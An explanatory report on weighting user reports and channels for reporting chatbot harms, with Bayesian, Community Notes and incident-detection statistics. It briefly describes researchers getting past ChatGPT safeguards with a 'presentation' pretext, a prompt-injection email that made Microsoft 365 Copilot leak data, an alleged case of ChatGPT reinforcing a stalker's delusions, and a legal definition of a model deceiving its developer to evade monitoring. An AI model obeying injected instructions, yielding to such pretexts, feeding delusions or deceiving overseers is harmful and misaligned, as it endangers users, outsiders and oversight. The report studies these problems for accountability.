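Some people's reports can be much more informative than others'. Someone who flags 30% of bad posts and 30% of good ones has a ratio of 1, so their reports carry no information. A partisan who flags 60% of the other side's bad posts and 40% of its harmless ones has a ratio of 1.5. About six independent reports from such people would provide as much evidence as one from the reporter in the table.

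A ratio can fall below 1. If someone flags 10% of bad posts and 90% of good ones, then under the formula, their report counts as evidence that the post is fine. If a platform applied this literally, accounts with terrible records could protect a friend's harmful post by reporting it, so it would be safer to ignore such reports.

### Learning who is reliable

Platforms have to estimate these ratios from experience. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm called Detective that does this while it looks for fake news. Earlier spam filters gave trusted reporters more weight, but took each reporter's trustworthiness as given.

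Detective works in rounds, which could be days:

1. News stories spread through the network, and some of the people who see a story flag it as fake.
2. For each user, Detective picks plausible accuracy rates for fake and genuine stories, based on that user's record.
3. It applies Bayes' rule to the flags and to the silence of other viewers, and calculates the chance that each story is fake.
4. It multiplies that chance by the number of people who would still see the story if it stayed up, and sends the highest-scoring stories to an expert.
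5. The platform blocks the stories that the expert finds fake, and Detective updates the record of everyone who saw a checked story.

A short record can mislead, so the estimate of a reporter's accuracy starts from typical rates and changes as evidence comes in. Suppose a typical reporter flags 30% of bad posts and 10% of good ones, and the platform gives that starting estimate the weight of ten posts of each kind. A reporter then flags 12 of 20 bad posts and 2 of 40 good ones. Her raw rates are 60% and 5%, but the blended estimates are (3 + 12) / (10 + 20) = 50% and (1 + 2) / (10 + 40) = 6%. The platform therefore estimates that she is about 8 times as likely to flag a bad post as a good one, up from 3 times when she started. This ratio will approach 12 if she keeps reporting at the same raw rates.

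The random choice in step 2 prevents the algorithm from settling on the wrong people. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine one user who is known to be slightly better than a coin toss and another who is either always right or always wrong. An algorithm that uses a single best estimate for each person may keep following the first user and never check the stories that would show which kind of user the second is. Detective sometimes assumes the second user is always right and sometimes assumes they are always wrong, so it eventually sends one of those stories for review. For a simplified version of the problem, Tschiatschek and colleagues proved that Detective's average performance approaches that of an algorithm given everyone's accuracy, although this could take a very long time in the worst case.

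The test of Detective used a network of 4,039 Facebook users with simulated news and flags. In each of 100 rounds, 25 new stories appeared and an expert could check five. Some users judged stories correctly 90% of the time, others 50%, and saboteurs only 10%. Detective performed nearly as well as an algorithm that was given every user's accuracy, and it still worked when most users were saboteurs. A version that gave every user's flags equal weight performed worse as the number of saboteurs grew.

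Detective could easily learn how the simulated saboteurs behaved because they were consistently wrong. A real attacker could report honestly for months and then lie about one target, and Detective would give the lie full weight. Real users may also be less consistent than simulated ones. In a study of LinkedIn data cited by Tschiatschek and colleagues, Freeman found that only a few users were persistently good at spotting fake accounts. A platform may therefore get most of the benefit of weighting reporters by identifying the few who are unusually good and treating everyone else as roughly average.

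### Finding reports that are not independent

Detective also depends on people flagging stories independently, but brigaders deliberately coordinate their flags. A platform can look for accounts that report the same posts more often than chance would explain. Posts that turned out to be harmless are the most useful evidence, because careful reporters will agree about the harmful ones without coordinating.

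Suppose two accounts have seen the same 980 harmless posts, and each has reported 49 of them. If they made their mistakes independently, they would have about 49 × 49 / 980 = 2.45 reports in common. If they have 40 in common, something links them. One person may run both accounts, the same group may be instructing their owners, or the owners may simply share a political opinion.

Correlated reports contain less information than the same number of independent ones, whatever the reason for the correlation, so a platform can give them less weight without knowing whether they were coordinated. To punish brigading, it needs more evidence, such as identical wording, shared devices, reports that arrive within minutes of each other, or a set of dormant accounts that become active on the same day.

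A rough correction from survey statistics turns *n* linked reports into a smaller effective number:

effective reports = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the reporters, from 0 (fully independent) to 1 (perfect copies). In the earlier example, ten independent reports would make it almost certain that the post was bad. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports count as only 1.8 independent ones, and the probability that the post was bad is about 48%. At 0.9, they count as 1.1, and the probability falls to 13%.

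Honest reports can be linked too. A credible threat may prompt dozens of the victim's friends to report it within an hour. If the platform counted these as one report and sent it to the back of the queue, it would fail the victim when speed mattered. A better response to a sudden burst is for a moderator to review the post once, promptly, and decide based on its content.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

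In X's Community Notes, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. To keep a one-sided crowd from deciding which notes appear, X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta adopted X's open-source algorithm in 2025.

The algorithm, as Laprevotte describes it, predicts each rating (0, 0.5 or 1) from four terms:

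predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

The first term is the overall average, and the second reflects how generous the rater is. The values of *f* place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from who agreed with whom in the past. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the last term raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, *i*(note), is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. X publishes a note if *i*(note) is at least 0.40, the note's viewpoint value is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes several other checks.

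Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 lean the other. One note has support from 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, while another has support from 70% of each. In a simple vote, the partisan note wins by 74% to 70%. If each side counts equally, the partisan note scores 50% and the other still scores 70%. The algorithm reaches a similar result by attributing most of the partisan note's support to the raters' viewpoint.

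The drawback is that most notes never appear. X publishes about 9% of them, and Meta reports 6% for its own version. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reviews research finding that about 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. Accurate notes are also less likely to be shown when they address polarising topics such as national elections, where a neutral correction might be most useful.

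Many notes fail because too few people rate them. The algorithm in effect gives each new note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness, so that a handful of friends can't get it published. After adjusting for the raters' generosity and viewpoints, a note whose ratings average 0.6 needs 18 of them to reach the threshold, and one that averages 0.5 needs 36. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other main check, and found that a third had high enough ratings on average but too few of them. Of the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

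Notes that do appear are often late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites research showing that the median delay between a post and its note is 18.1 hours, while a post gets half its reposts in 6.25 hours on average. For posts with health misinformation, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours from post to first note and another 7.2 hours to a verdict. A visible note can reduce reposts by 45–62%, but most of the audience has usually seen the post by the time the note appears.

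X now uses AI to write notes faster. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a system built on X's Grok models that picks posts, drafts notes, tries again after one and three hours if a note has not succeeded, and deletes drafts that are likely to fail. People still have to rate the notes, so the system helps only if there are enough raters.

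Two other proposals would make better use of existing ratings. Arora and colleagues searched the social network Bluesky for posts repeating claims that X users had corrected. Of 340 claims from one week in May 2026, 140 recurred there, and nearly half of the matching posts appeared after a helpful note existed. About 73% of their software's matches between notes and posts were correct, so it would attach many notes to the wrong posts. Laprevotte would publish a note once its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X had published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 additional notes, but it published the notes that X had also published only 0.9 hours sooner, so it would improve coverage much more than speed.

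Requiring agreement between opposing sides makes it harder for one side to publish a note but easier to block one. In simulations cited by Laprevotte, a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. Attackers can also pretend to hold the opposite view for a while and then supply false agreement. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that new ratings can take away a published note's helpful status, which removes it from the post, although X locks the status after two weeks.

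A platform could apply the same idea to reports by requiring complaints from both sides before restricting a contested political post. This rule wouldn't suit threats or intimate images, where a delay of hours matters and a single report from the victim may be enough. It would also fail when only one side recognises the harm, which is a common problem for minorities.

### When moderators wrongly reject justified reports

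Reputation scores depend on moderators' decisions, and moderators make mistakes. If they fail to recognise hatred against a minority, members of that minority who report it will look unreliable, and the platform will give their later reports less weight.

Suppose a woman sees 100 hateful posts and 900 harmless ones, and reports 60 of the hateful posts and 45 of the harmless ones. Her true likelihood ratio is 12, and 57% of her reports are justified. Moderators review all 1,000 posts but recognise only 40 of the hateful ones, 24 of which she reported. They classify the other 60 hateful posts as harmless.

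| | True value | In the platform's records |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts she reported | 60 of 100 | 24 of 40 |
| Harmless posts she reported | 45 of 900 | 81 of 960 |
| Share of her reports that were justified | 57% | 23% |
| Likelihood ratio | 12 | 7 |

A score based on the share of reports that moderators accept would more than halve. The likelihood ratio falls less, because it also gives her credit for the many harmless posts she didn't report. But if she reports mainly coded slurs that moderators don't understand, she will score poorly on both measures. In the extreme case, the only hateful posts that moderators recognise are the 40 she didn't report, so her ratio falls to zero and the formula would treat her report as proof that a post was harmless.

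Results from HateAid and Appeals Centre Europe suggest that platforms often reject justified reports. Neither organisation measured reputation scores or compared reporters from different groups, so their results don't show how large the penalty is.

Platforms could reduce the problem and still weight reports. They could score reporters separately for each subject, so that someone who is poor at spotting spam can still be a trusted reporter of racism. They could also use scores only to decide which reports to review first, and reserve some review time for a random sample of reports from people with low scores. A report that a platform closes without review should not count against the reporter, and a successful appeal should correct the reporter's record. Trusted flagger status is only for organisations, so it doesn't help an individual with a low score.

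Detective would also send more of these reports for review, because it occasionally selects reports from people with doubtful reliability. But the algorithm treats the expert's verdict as correct, so if the experts don't understand the slurs either, each extra review will lower the reporter's score further. To prevent this, the platform needs reviewers who know the language and community well enough to recognise what she is reporting.

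## Where people can report harm from a chatbot

Several users can report the same social media post, and a platform can weigh their reports together. A chatbot conversation usually has only one reader, so an AI company will receive no more than one report about most harmful answers. A single report is weak evidence, but the company can check it by reading the conversation if the report identifies it. Relatives and victims often can't identify the conversation because they have never seen it.

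### How a chatbot report differs from a flag

If a moderator removes a flagged public post, nobody else will see that copy. But a chatbot writes its answers on demand, so deleting one doesn't stop the model from giving the next person a similar answer.

The remedy depends on what went wrong. If the model tends to agree with users' delusions, the company has to change the model or the instructions it runs on. If ChatGPT relied on a bad website, OpenAI says its staff may filter that site out of later answers. If a user is deliberately using the chatbot to hurt someone, the company may need to suspend the account, even if every answer would have been harmless in another context.

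Companies also run software that looks for harmful conversations, but it misses things that people notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service faults, where an engineer can usually tell that something has broken. Software may do worse at detecting harm to a person outside the conversation, because much of the evidence won't appear in the chat.

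### Reporting an answer from inside the chatbot

A ChatGPT user who wants to report a dangerous answer taps the thumbs-down button, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Someone who liked the answer but later realised it was dangerous might not think to look under the button for disliking an answer.

OpenAI has separate ways to report material that other people can see. Users can report a custom version of ChatGPT, known as a GPT, or just their conversation with it. Readers of a shared conversation can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* ChatGPT Sites have no reporting button, so visitors have to use a web form.

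| Who is reporting | Route at OpenAI | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| User who received the answer | Thumbs down, then "Safety or Legal concern" | The message in their own account |
| User of a custom GPT | "Report", then the GPT or the conversation | Access to the GPT |
| Reader of a shared conversation | "Report" on the shared page | The link |
| Visitor to a ChatGPT Site | Web form | The site's address |
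| Relative or victim | Web form | An explanation, and a web address if they have one |

When a user reports a message through the option beneath it, OpenAI can see which message they mean. The user doesn't have to copy out the conversation, but has to accept that staff may read it. At other companies, rating a message can also expose the conversation. Sharma and colleagues analysed Claude conversations that users had rated, so a thumbs up or down can provide the conversation itself as well as a satisfaction score.

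People using the web form have to provide more information themselves. In *Report Content*, OpenAI asks for web addresses where available and, from anyone who thinks the content is illegal, a detailed explanation that names the specific law if possible. It warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. Mistral AI, the French company behind the chatbot Le Chat, requires the web address and normally a name and email address as well.

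These forms suit a public page better than a private chat. A mother worried about what a chatbot is telling her adult son has no link to his conversation. She may not be able to name a law, because encouraging a delusion isn't obviously illegal. She couldn't get past the address field on Mistral's form. She could continue with OpenAI's, but staff might have nothing to look up.

Language can be another obstacle. OpenAI asks people in the EU to write in English. If they use another language, it translates their messages with internal tools and replies in English. Its official contact point for EU users is an AI chat interface, but they can also phone.

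Google Play's policy on AI-generated content requires Android apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. This covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and xAI's Grok, as well as companion apps. Google tells developers to use the reports to improve their filtering and moderation, but doesn't set a deadline for answering them. A companion app could therefore meet the requirement and still leave reports unanswered, a problem some users described in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*.

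### Twenty reports and one reply

OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports submitted through its web form. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested whether it did. Its researchers created a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. They sometimes got around ChatGPT's safeguards by saying the request was for a presentation. The answers included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets.

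The researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers separately through the form and watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. They received one reply, after seven days, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reply didn't specify which report it was answering or what OpenAI would do about the problem.

OpenAI may have merged the reports, since they came from one account on one day, and meant its reply to cover all of them. But the person who sent them couldn't have known that. The test measured replies, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI used the reports to change the model. The "presentation" pretext doesn't explain the silence either, because a company can acknowledge a report before deciding whether it is justified.

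The DSA's duty to confirm receipt of a notice may not apply to reports about a private answer written by the company's own model, because Article 16 was designed for material that users store or publish. Article 16 also covers only notices about content believed to be illegal, and much harmful advice is legal.

### What OpenAI publishes about reports

OpenAI states on its transparency page that it made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. The page gives no worldwide total for the reports that users sent to OpenAI.

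OpenAI publishes data on notices in the EU, but its method can make response times look much shorter than they were. OpenAI says in its report for 2025 that it calculates a median time for each subcategory of complaint, then takes the median of those medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory received.

Suppose a category contains three subcategories:

| Subcategory | Reports | Median response time |
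|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 200 hours |
| B | 5 | 2 hours |
| C | 3 | 1 hour |

In this invented example, OpenAI's method gives the category a median of 2 hours, although about half of all 908 reports took 200 hours or more. Anyone comparing OpenAI with another service would need the subcategory counts to rule out such a distortion.

OpenAI also sorts notices by what the reporter alleged, even if its reviewers later find a different violation. This shows what people were worried about, but the number of notices about self-harm isn't the number of confirmed self-harm cases. When reviewers find no violation, OpenAI closes the report without further action. A report can count as unfounded because the rule was too narrow, as with the Instagram video in the opening example.

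### A victim's warning about a user

A chatbot can harm people who have never used it. In a lawsuit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged a man named Soelberg to see his mother as a threat. She never used ChatGPT and did not know what it was telling him, according to the complaint quoted by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025). A reporting form therefore could not have helped her.

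In another case, the victim did find out and warned OpenAI. On 9 April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued the company in California. She alleges that GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. The case also involves a warning from OpenAI's own systems. The account below is based on Doe's allegations, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) and Maggie Harrison Dupré's Futurism article *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*.

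1. OpenAI deactivated the man's account after flagging it for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons".
2. The next day, a human safety team reviewed the account and restored it. The chats included one titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting.
3. In November 2025 Doe sent OpenAI evidence of the abuse. OpenAI called it "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to look into it, but didn't follow up or restrict the account.
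4. In January 2026 police arrested the man. He faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

A court later found him incompetent to stand trial, and a procedural mistake led to his release. After Doe sued, OpenAI said it was reviewing her filing and had suspended the relevant accounts "with current information". On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

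If Doe's account is accurate, OpenAI had a working channel for her complaint but no reliable way to act on it. It also had two separate reasons for concern, which were more informative together. Suppose that 1% of the accounts a classifier flags for violence belong to dangerous people, and that an outsider is 30 times as likely to send a detailed warning about a dangerous user as about a harmless one. The warning would raise the probability that a flagged user is dangerous from 1% to about 23% (odds of 30 to 99). That would justify another careful look at an account that staff had already cleared, though it wouldn't prove that the man was dangerous.

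### Whether a company should act on such a warning

Outsiders can file false reports. A controlling former partner, for example, could accuse a victim to get her account suspended or to make the company read her private chats. Meta distrusts strangers' reports about intimate images for a similar reason, but an AI company may be able to check a claim about a chatbot user against that user's conversations.

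That check takes away some of the user's privacy, and a suspension is a greater loss. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, asks whether a court could also cut off someone's Gmail if there was reason to think they had used it for crime. It adds that the man was not a party to the case, so he couldn't defend his right to speak. This objection applies more to a court order than to a company enforcing its own rules, but a company can make the same mistake if it acts on one side's story.

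Besides suspending an account, OpenAI could also preserve the chats, have a specialist review them, or change how the model responds to that user. Doe asked OpenAI to preserve the man's chat transcripts, which she believed contained information she needed to protect herself. When Dupré wrote about the case, OpenAI had suspended his accounts but had not agreed to her other requests.

OpenAI doesn't promise victims this kind of help on its standard form. It tells people that their reports are confidential and that they should receive an acknowledgement. If OpenAI acts on a policy violation, it will notify the "content owner". In a stalking case, the stalker would therefore learn the result, while the victim might hear nothing. He might also retaliate if he guessed that she had reported him.

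A company may also deny that it has any duty to protect outsiders. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A detailed notice like Doe's makes it harder for a company to argue that it could not have known. The argument that it had no duty to warn could still succeed, because knowing about a danger doesn't automatically create that legal duty.

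OpenAI has since added a feature that lets it alert someone close to a user, but not one that lets that person report concerns to OpenAI. With Trusted Contact, an adult user can nominate someone whom OpenAI may notify if software and trained reviewers find signs of a serious risk of self-harm. The rollout began in May 2026, and the contact must accept the invitation within a week, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026). The feature would not have helped Doe, because the user chooses the contact and the alerts concern danger to the user.

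A victim can also go to the police, who can request data from the company. OpenAI received only 28 emergency requests from governments worldwide in the first half of 2026, for a service with more than a billion users. Dupré reports that Futurism alone had found at least ten cases in which a chatbot reinforced someone's fixation on another person, with results that included domestic abuse and stalking. Those cases came from journalism, so they don't show how common the problem is.

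### Researchers who report flaws

Some flaws are invisible to both users and victims. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how security testers extracted sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. They put malicious instructions in an email, a technique called prompt injection. Copilot followed the instructions without the user's knowledge, so an ordinary user would have had no reason to press thumbs down.

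Security researchers normally report a software flaw privately to the developer, give the developer time to fix it, and then publish the details. They can attach a complete record without exposing anyone's private life, because they usually work with test accounts. This makes a good flaw report easier to investigate than a victim's complaint.

Flaws in AI models can be harder to confirm than ordinary software bugs, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack works in 2% of attempts, an engineer who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it work. A useful report therefore needs the exact prompt, the model version, any tools the model could use, and the number of attempts and successes. The same attack may also work on models from other companies, so a private report to one company can leave the others exposed.

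Researchers take a risk too, because security work can look like an attack. This happened when OpenAI temporarily banned @log4j. A company that wants reports of dangerous behaviour has to give researchers clear permission to test for it, or some will not report what they find.

### Complaints and incident reports under the law

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). ChatGPT has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission shares supervision with the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains.

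The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear to what extent the designation covers ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. OpenAI would then need to consider a conversation that encouraged a delusion even if ChatGPT never searched the web.

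None of this gives users a new right to have a harmful answer reviewed, but the designation may improve reporting indirectly. OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits. Similar audits found that many large platforms failed to reply properly to notices. Approved researchers will also be able to request data to study systemic risks, possibly including what users report and how OpenAI responds.

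The EU's AI Act has a separate system for reporting "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues list the Article 73 deadlines for high-risk AI systems as two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This presumably delays most of these incident reports too.

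General-purpose chatbots mostly fall under another article, Article 55, which requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports made under the two articles or to publish them. It also argues that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

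Both articles make companies responsible for reporting incidents, and a company may first learn of a death or injury from a relative's complaint. If staff close that complaint because it doesn't include a web address, the company may never recognise an incident it was supposed to report. People who suspect that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority under Article 85, but they may not have evidence of the breach.

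California has given the public a channel of its own. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from AI developers and from members of the public. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
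- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can't see most of the incidents that would qualify. For example, an employee might know that a model has deceived the company that built it, but an outsider is unlikely to. Doe could describe her experience on the form, but stalking by one user does not appear to meet any of the four definitions.

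New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses the same definition. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports of AI incidents specifically. Older online safety laws can fill part of the gap. For example, OpenAI has a form for Australians who believe it has broken their country's Online Safety Act, but those complaints go to OpenAI itself.

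### Public incident databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, or to a similar collection called AIAAIC. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near misses, and has a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that finds incidents by searching news reports.

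| Channel | How reports arrive | What qualifies | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incident reports | Companies must report | Serious incidents, excluding near misses | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers must report, the public may | Critical safety incidents | No duty to publish |
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly based on news | Alleged harms and near misses | Entries and their sources |
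| OECD monitor | Software searches the news | Incidents and potential dangers | Entries with AI-written summaries |

These databases include harms that the laws exclude, but usually only after the news has covered them. Mengesha and colleagues find that the databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harm. A lawsuit with a named company and a frightening story is likely to get an entry. If thousands of people each followed slightly worse medical advice from a chatbot, the harm probably wouldn't be recorded, because no single case would interest a journalist.

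The OECD's entry on Doe's lawsuit shows how much accuracy can be lost before a report reaches a database. *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (OECD, 2026) first attributes the claims to the lawsuit, but its AI-generated summary then states as fact that OpenAI failed to restrict the man's access "despite repeated warnings". The entry is dated by the press coverage, 10 April 2026, about five months after Doe contacted OpenAI. A disclaimer says the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but someone who downloads thousands of entries for analysis may never read it.

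Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 2025 entries described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. They estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The sixfold rise in entries is therefore a poor measure of how many more people were harmed.

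A public entry also rarely contains enough information to show why the harm happened. Ezell and colleagues note that companies seldom volunteer sensitive records such as a model's written reasoning or an agent's browsing history. They recommend that developers keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. In Doe's case, the logs could show whether ChatGPT encouraged the man unprompted or followed his instructions, and whether staff saw her warning when they had his chats open. The news reports and the OECD's entry don't establish either point.

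## Detecting an incident in a stream of feedback

A large chatbot service gets complaints every day, even when nothing has changed. Some users dislike a correct answer, some press the wrong button, and a few have found a real fault. An incident is an event that causes or nearly causes harm, or a fault that degrades the service for many users. To detect one, the provider needs to know how many complaints are normal and how much that number varies by chance.

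### Rates and baselines

Providers usually track a rate, such as negative ratings per thousand responses, because a raw count rises whenever more people use the service. They compare it with a baseline, the rate in a similar period or group when the service was working normally. Usage changes over the week, so earlier Mondays are a better baseline for a Monday than the Sunday before.

Users rate so few answers that it takes a lot of data to confirm a small change. Suppose users give a negative rating to 0.1% of responses, and a new version raises this to 0.11%, a relative increase of 10%. The number of responses the provider needs from each version is about

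*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here *n* is about 1.6 million. The old version would get about 1,600 negative ratings and the new one about 1,760, while chance alone typically moves the gap between two such counts by about 60.

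If the new version doubled the rate, about 23,500 responses per version would be enough. A busy service can therefore confirm a severe fault within minutes, but it may need days to confirm a slight decline in quality. The formula also assumes that ratings are independent, which they aren't if one angry user rates 20 answers.

### Why rare harms disappear in totals

Suppose a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations and 5% of victims report it. A million conversations will produce 100 victims and five reports. If users also give about 1,000 ordinary negative ratings, the five reports raise the total to about 1,005. Chance typically moves a count of 1,000 by about 32 (its square root), so the extra five would go unnoticed.

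The same five reports stand out in a category that normally gets one report per million conversations. Such a category will get five or more by chance only about once in 270 periods. That is a good reason to read the five conversations, although it doesn't prove anything has changed.

Using smaller categories also means checking more of them, and a provider that checked 200 every day would get about five false alarms a week. It can reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence in categories where mistakes do little damage. For the most serious categories, such as encouragement of suicide, it doesn't need a statistical test, because a single report is enough reason to read the conversation.

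### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart is a simple way to watch a count or rate over time. Suppose a service with steady traffic gets an average of 100 safety reports a day.

1. The provider collects daily counts from a period with no known fault and calculates the average.
2. It estimates how much the count varies from day to day. For independent reports, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average, or 10.
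3. It sets an upper limit three standard deviations above the average, at 130.
4. It investigates any day that exceeds the limit.

In normal operation, the daily count will exceed this limit of 130 less than once a year. The chart detects sudden faults well but is slow to detect small, lasting ones. If a fault raises the average to 110, each day has less than a 3% chance of exceeding the limit, and the first alarm will take about five weeks on average.

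A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster in such cases because it adds up small excesses:

today's sum = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's sum + today's reports − 105)

The 105 is halfway between the normal average of 100 and the 110 that the provider wants to detect. The sum tends to fall back to zero on normal days and climbs during a lasting fault. In this invented example, the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 50.

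| Day | Reports | Reports minus 105 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 108 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 118 | 13 | 23 |
| 5 | 103 | −2 | 21 |
| 6 | 115 | 10 | 31 |
| 7 | 111 | 6 | 37 |
| 8 | 120 | 15 | 52 (alarm) |

No single day came near 130. With these settings, a rise to 110 takes about ten days to detect on average, and false alarms happen only every couple of years.

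Both methods fail if the provider underestimates normal variation. Reports often arrive in bunches, for example after a screenshot spreads online. If the true standard deviation is 30, about one normal day in six will exceed the limit of 130. The provider should measure the variation in its own past data, and track reports relative to traffic if traffic is growing.

### Comparing shares of reports

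Drug regulators have to look for side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each drug. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which uses only the reports. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a certain side effect with the same share for other drugs. An AI company can do the same with model versions and types of complaint. The numbers below are invented.

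| | Reports of answers encouraging self-harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | *a* = 12 | *b* = 388 | 400 |
| Other versions | *c* = 30 | *d* = 5,970 | 6,000 |

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

1. Self-harm makes up 12 of the 400 reports about the new version, or 3%.
2. It makes up 30 of the 6,000 reports about other versions, or 0.5%.
3. The PRR is 3 / 0.5 = 6.
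4. If the version made no difference, we would expect the new one to have 400 × 42 / 6,400 = 2.6 self-harm reports, not 12. A chi-squared statistic measures how surprising this gap is, and here it is about 32.

*The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*, a study of a severe drug reaction, gives the usual criteria for a signal: at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. The example easily meets all three.

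A company that compares 20 versions across 500 types of complaint will test 10,000 pairs, and about 500 could pass a 5% significance test by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit such false alarms. The correction ranks the *m* results from the smallest *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real link) to the largest. It then finds the last result whose *p*-value is at most 0.05 × rank / *m*, and accepts that result and every result ranked before it. On average, this keeps false alarms to about 5% of accepted signals.

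The PRR depends on what else people report, so it doesn't measure risk. Suppose the new version is also slow, and 3,600 users complain about that. The 12 self-harm reports are now 0.3% of 4,000 reports, and the PRR falls from 6 to 0.6. The signal has disappeared even though the harm is as common as before. To avoid this, the company could leave complaints about speed out of the table. The PRR also can't reveal a fault that affects every version equally, so it works best alongside a chart of the overall rate.

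### Grouping complaints by their text

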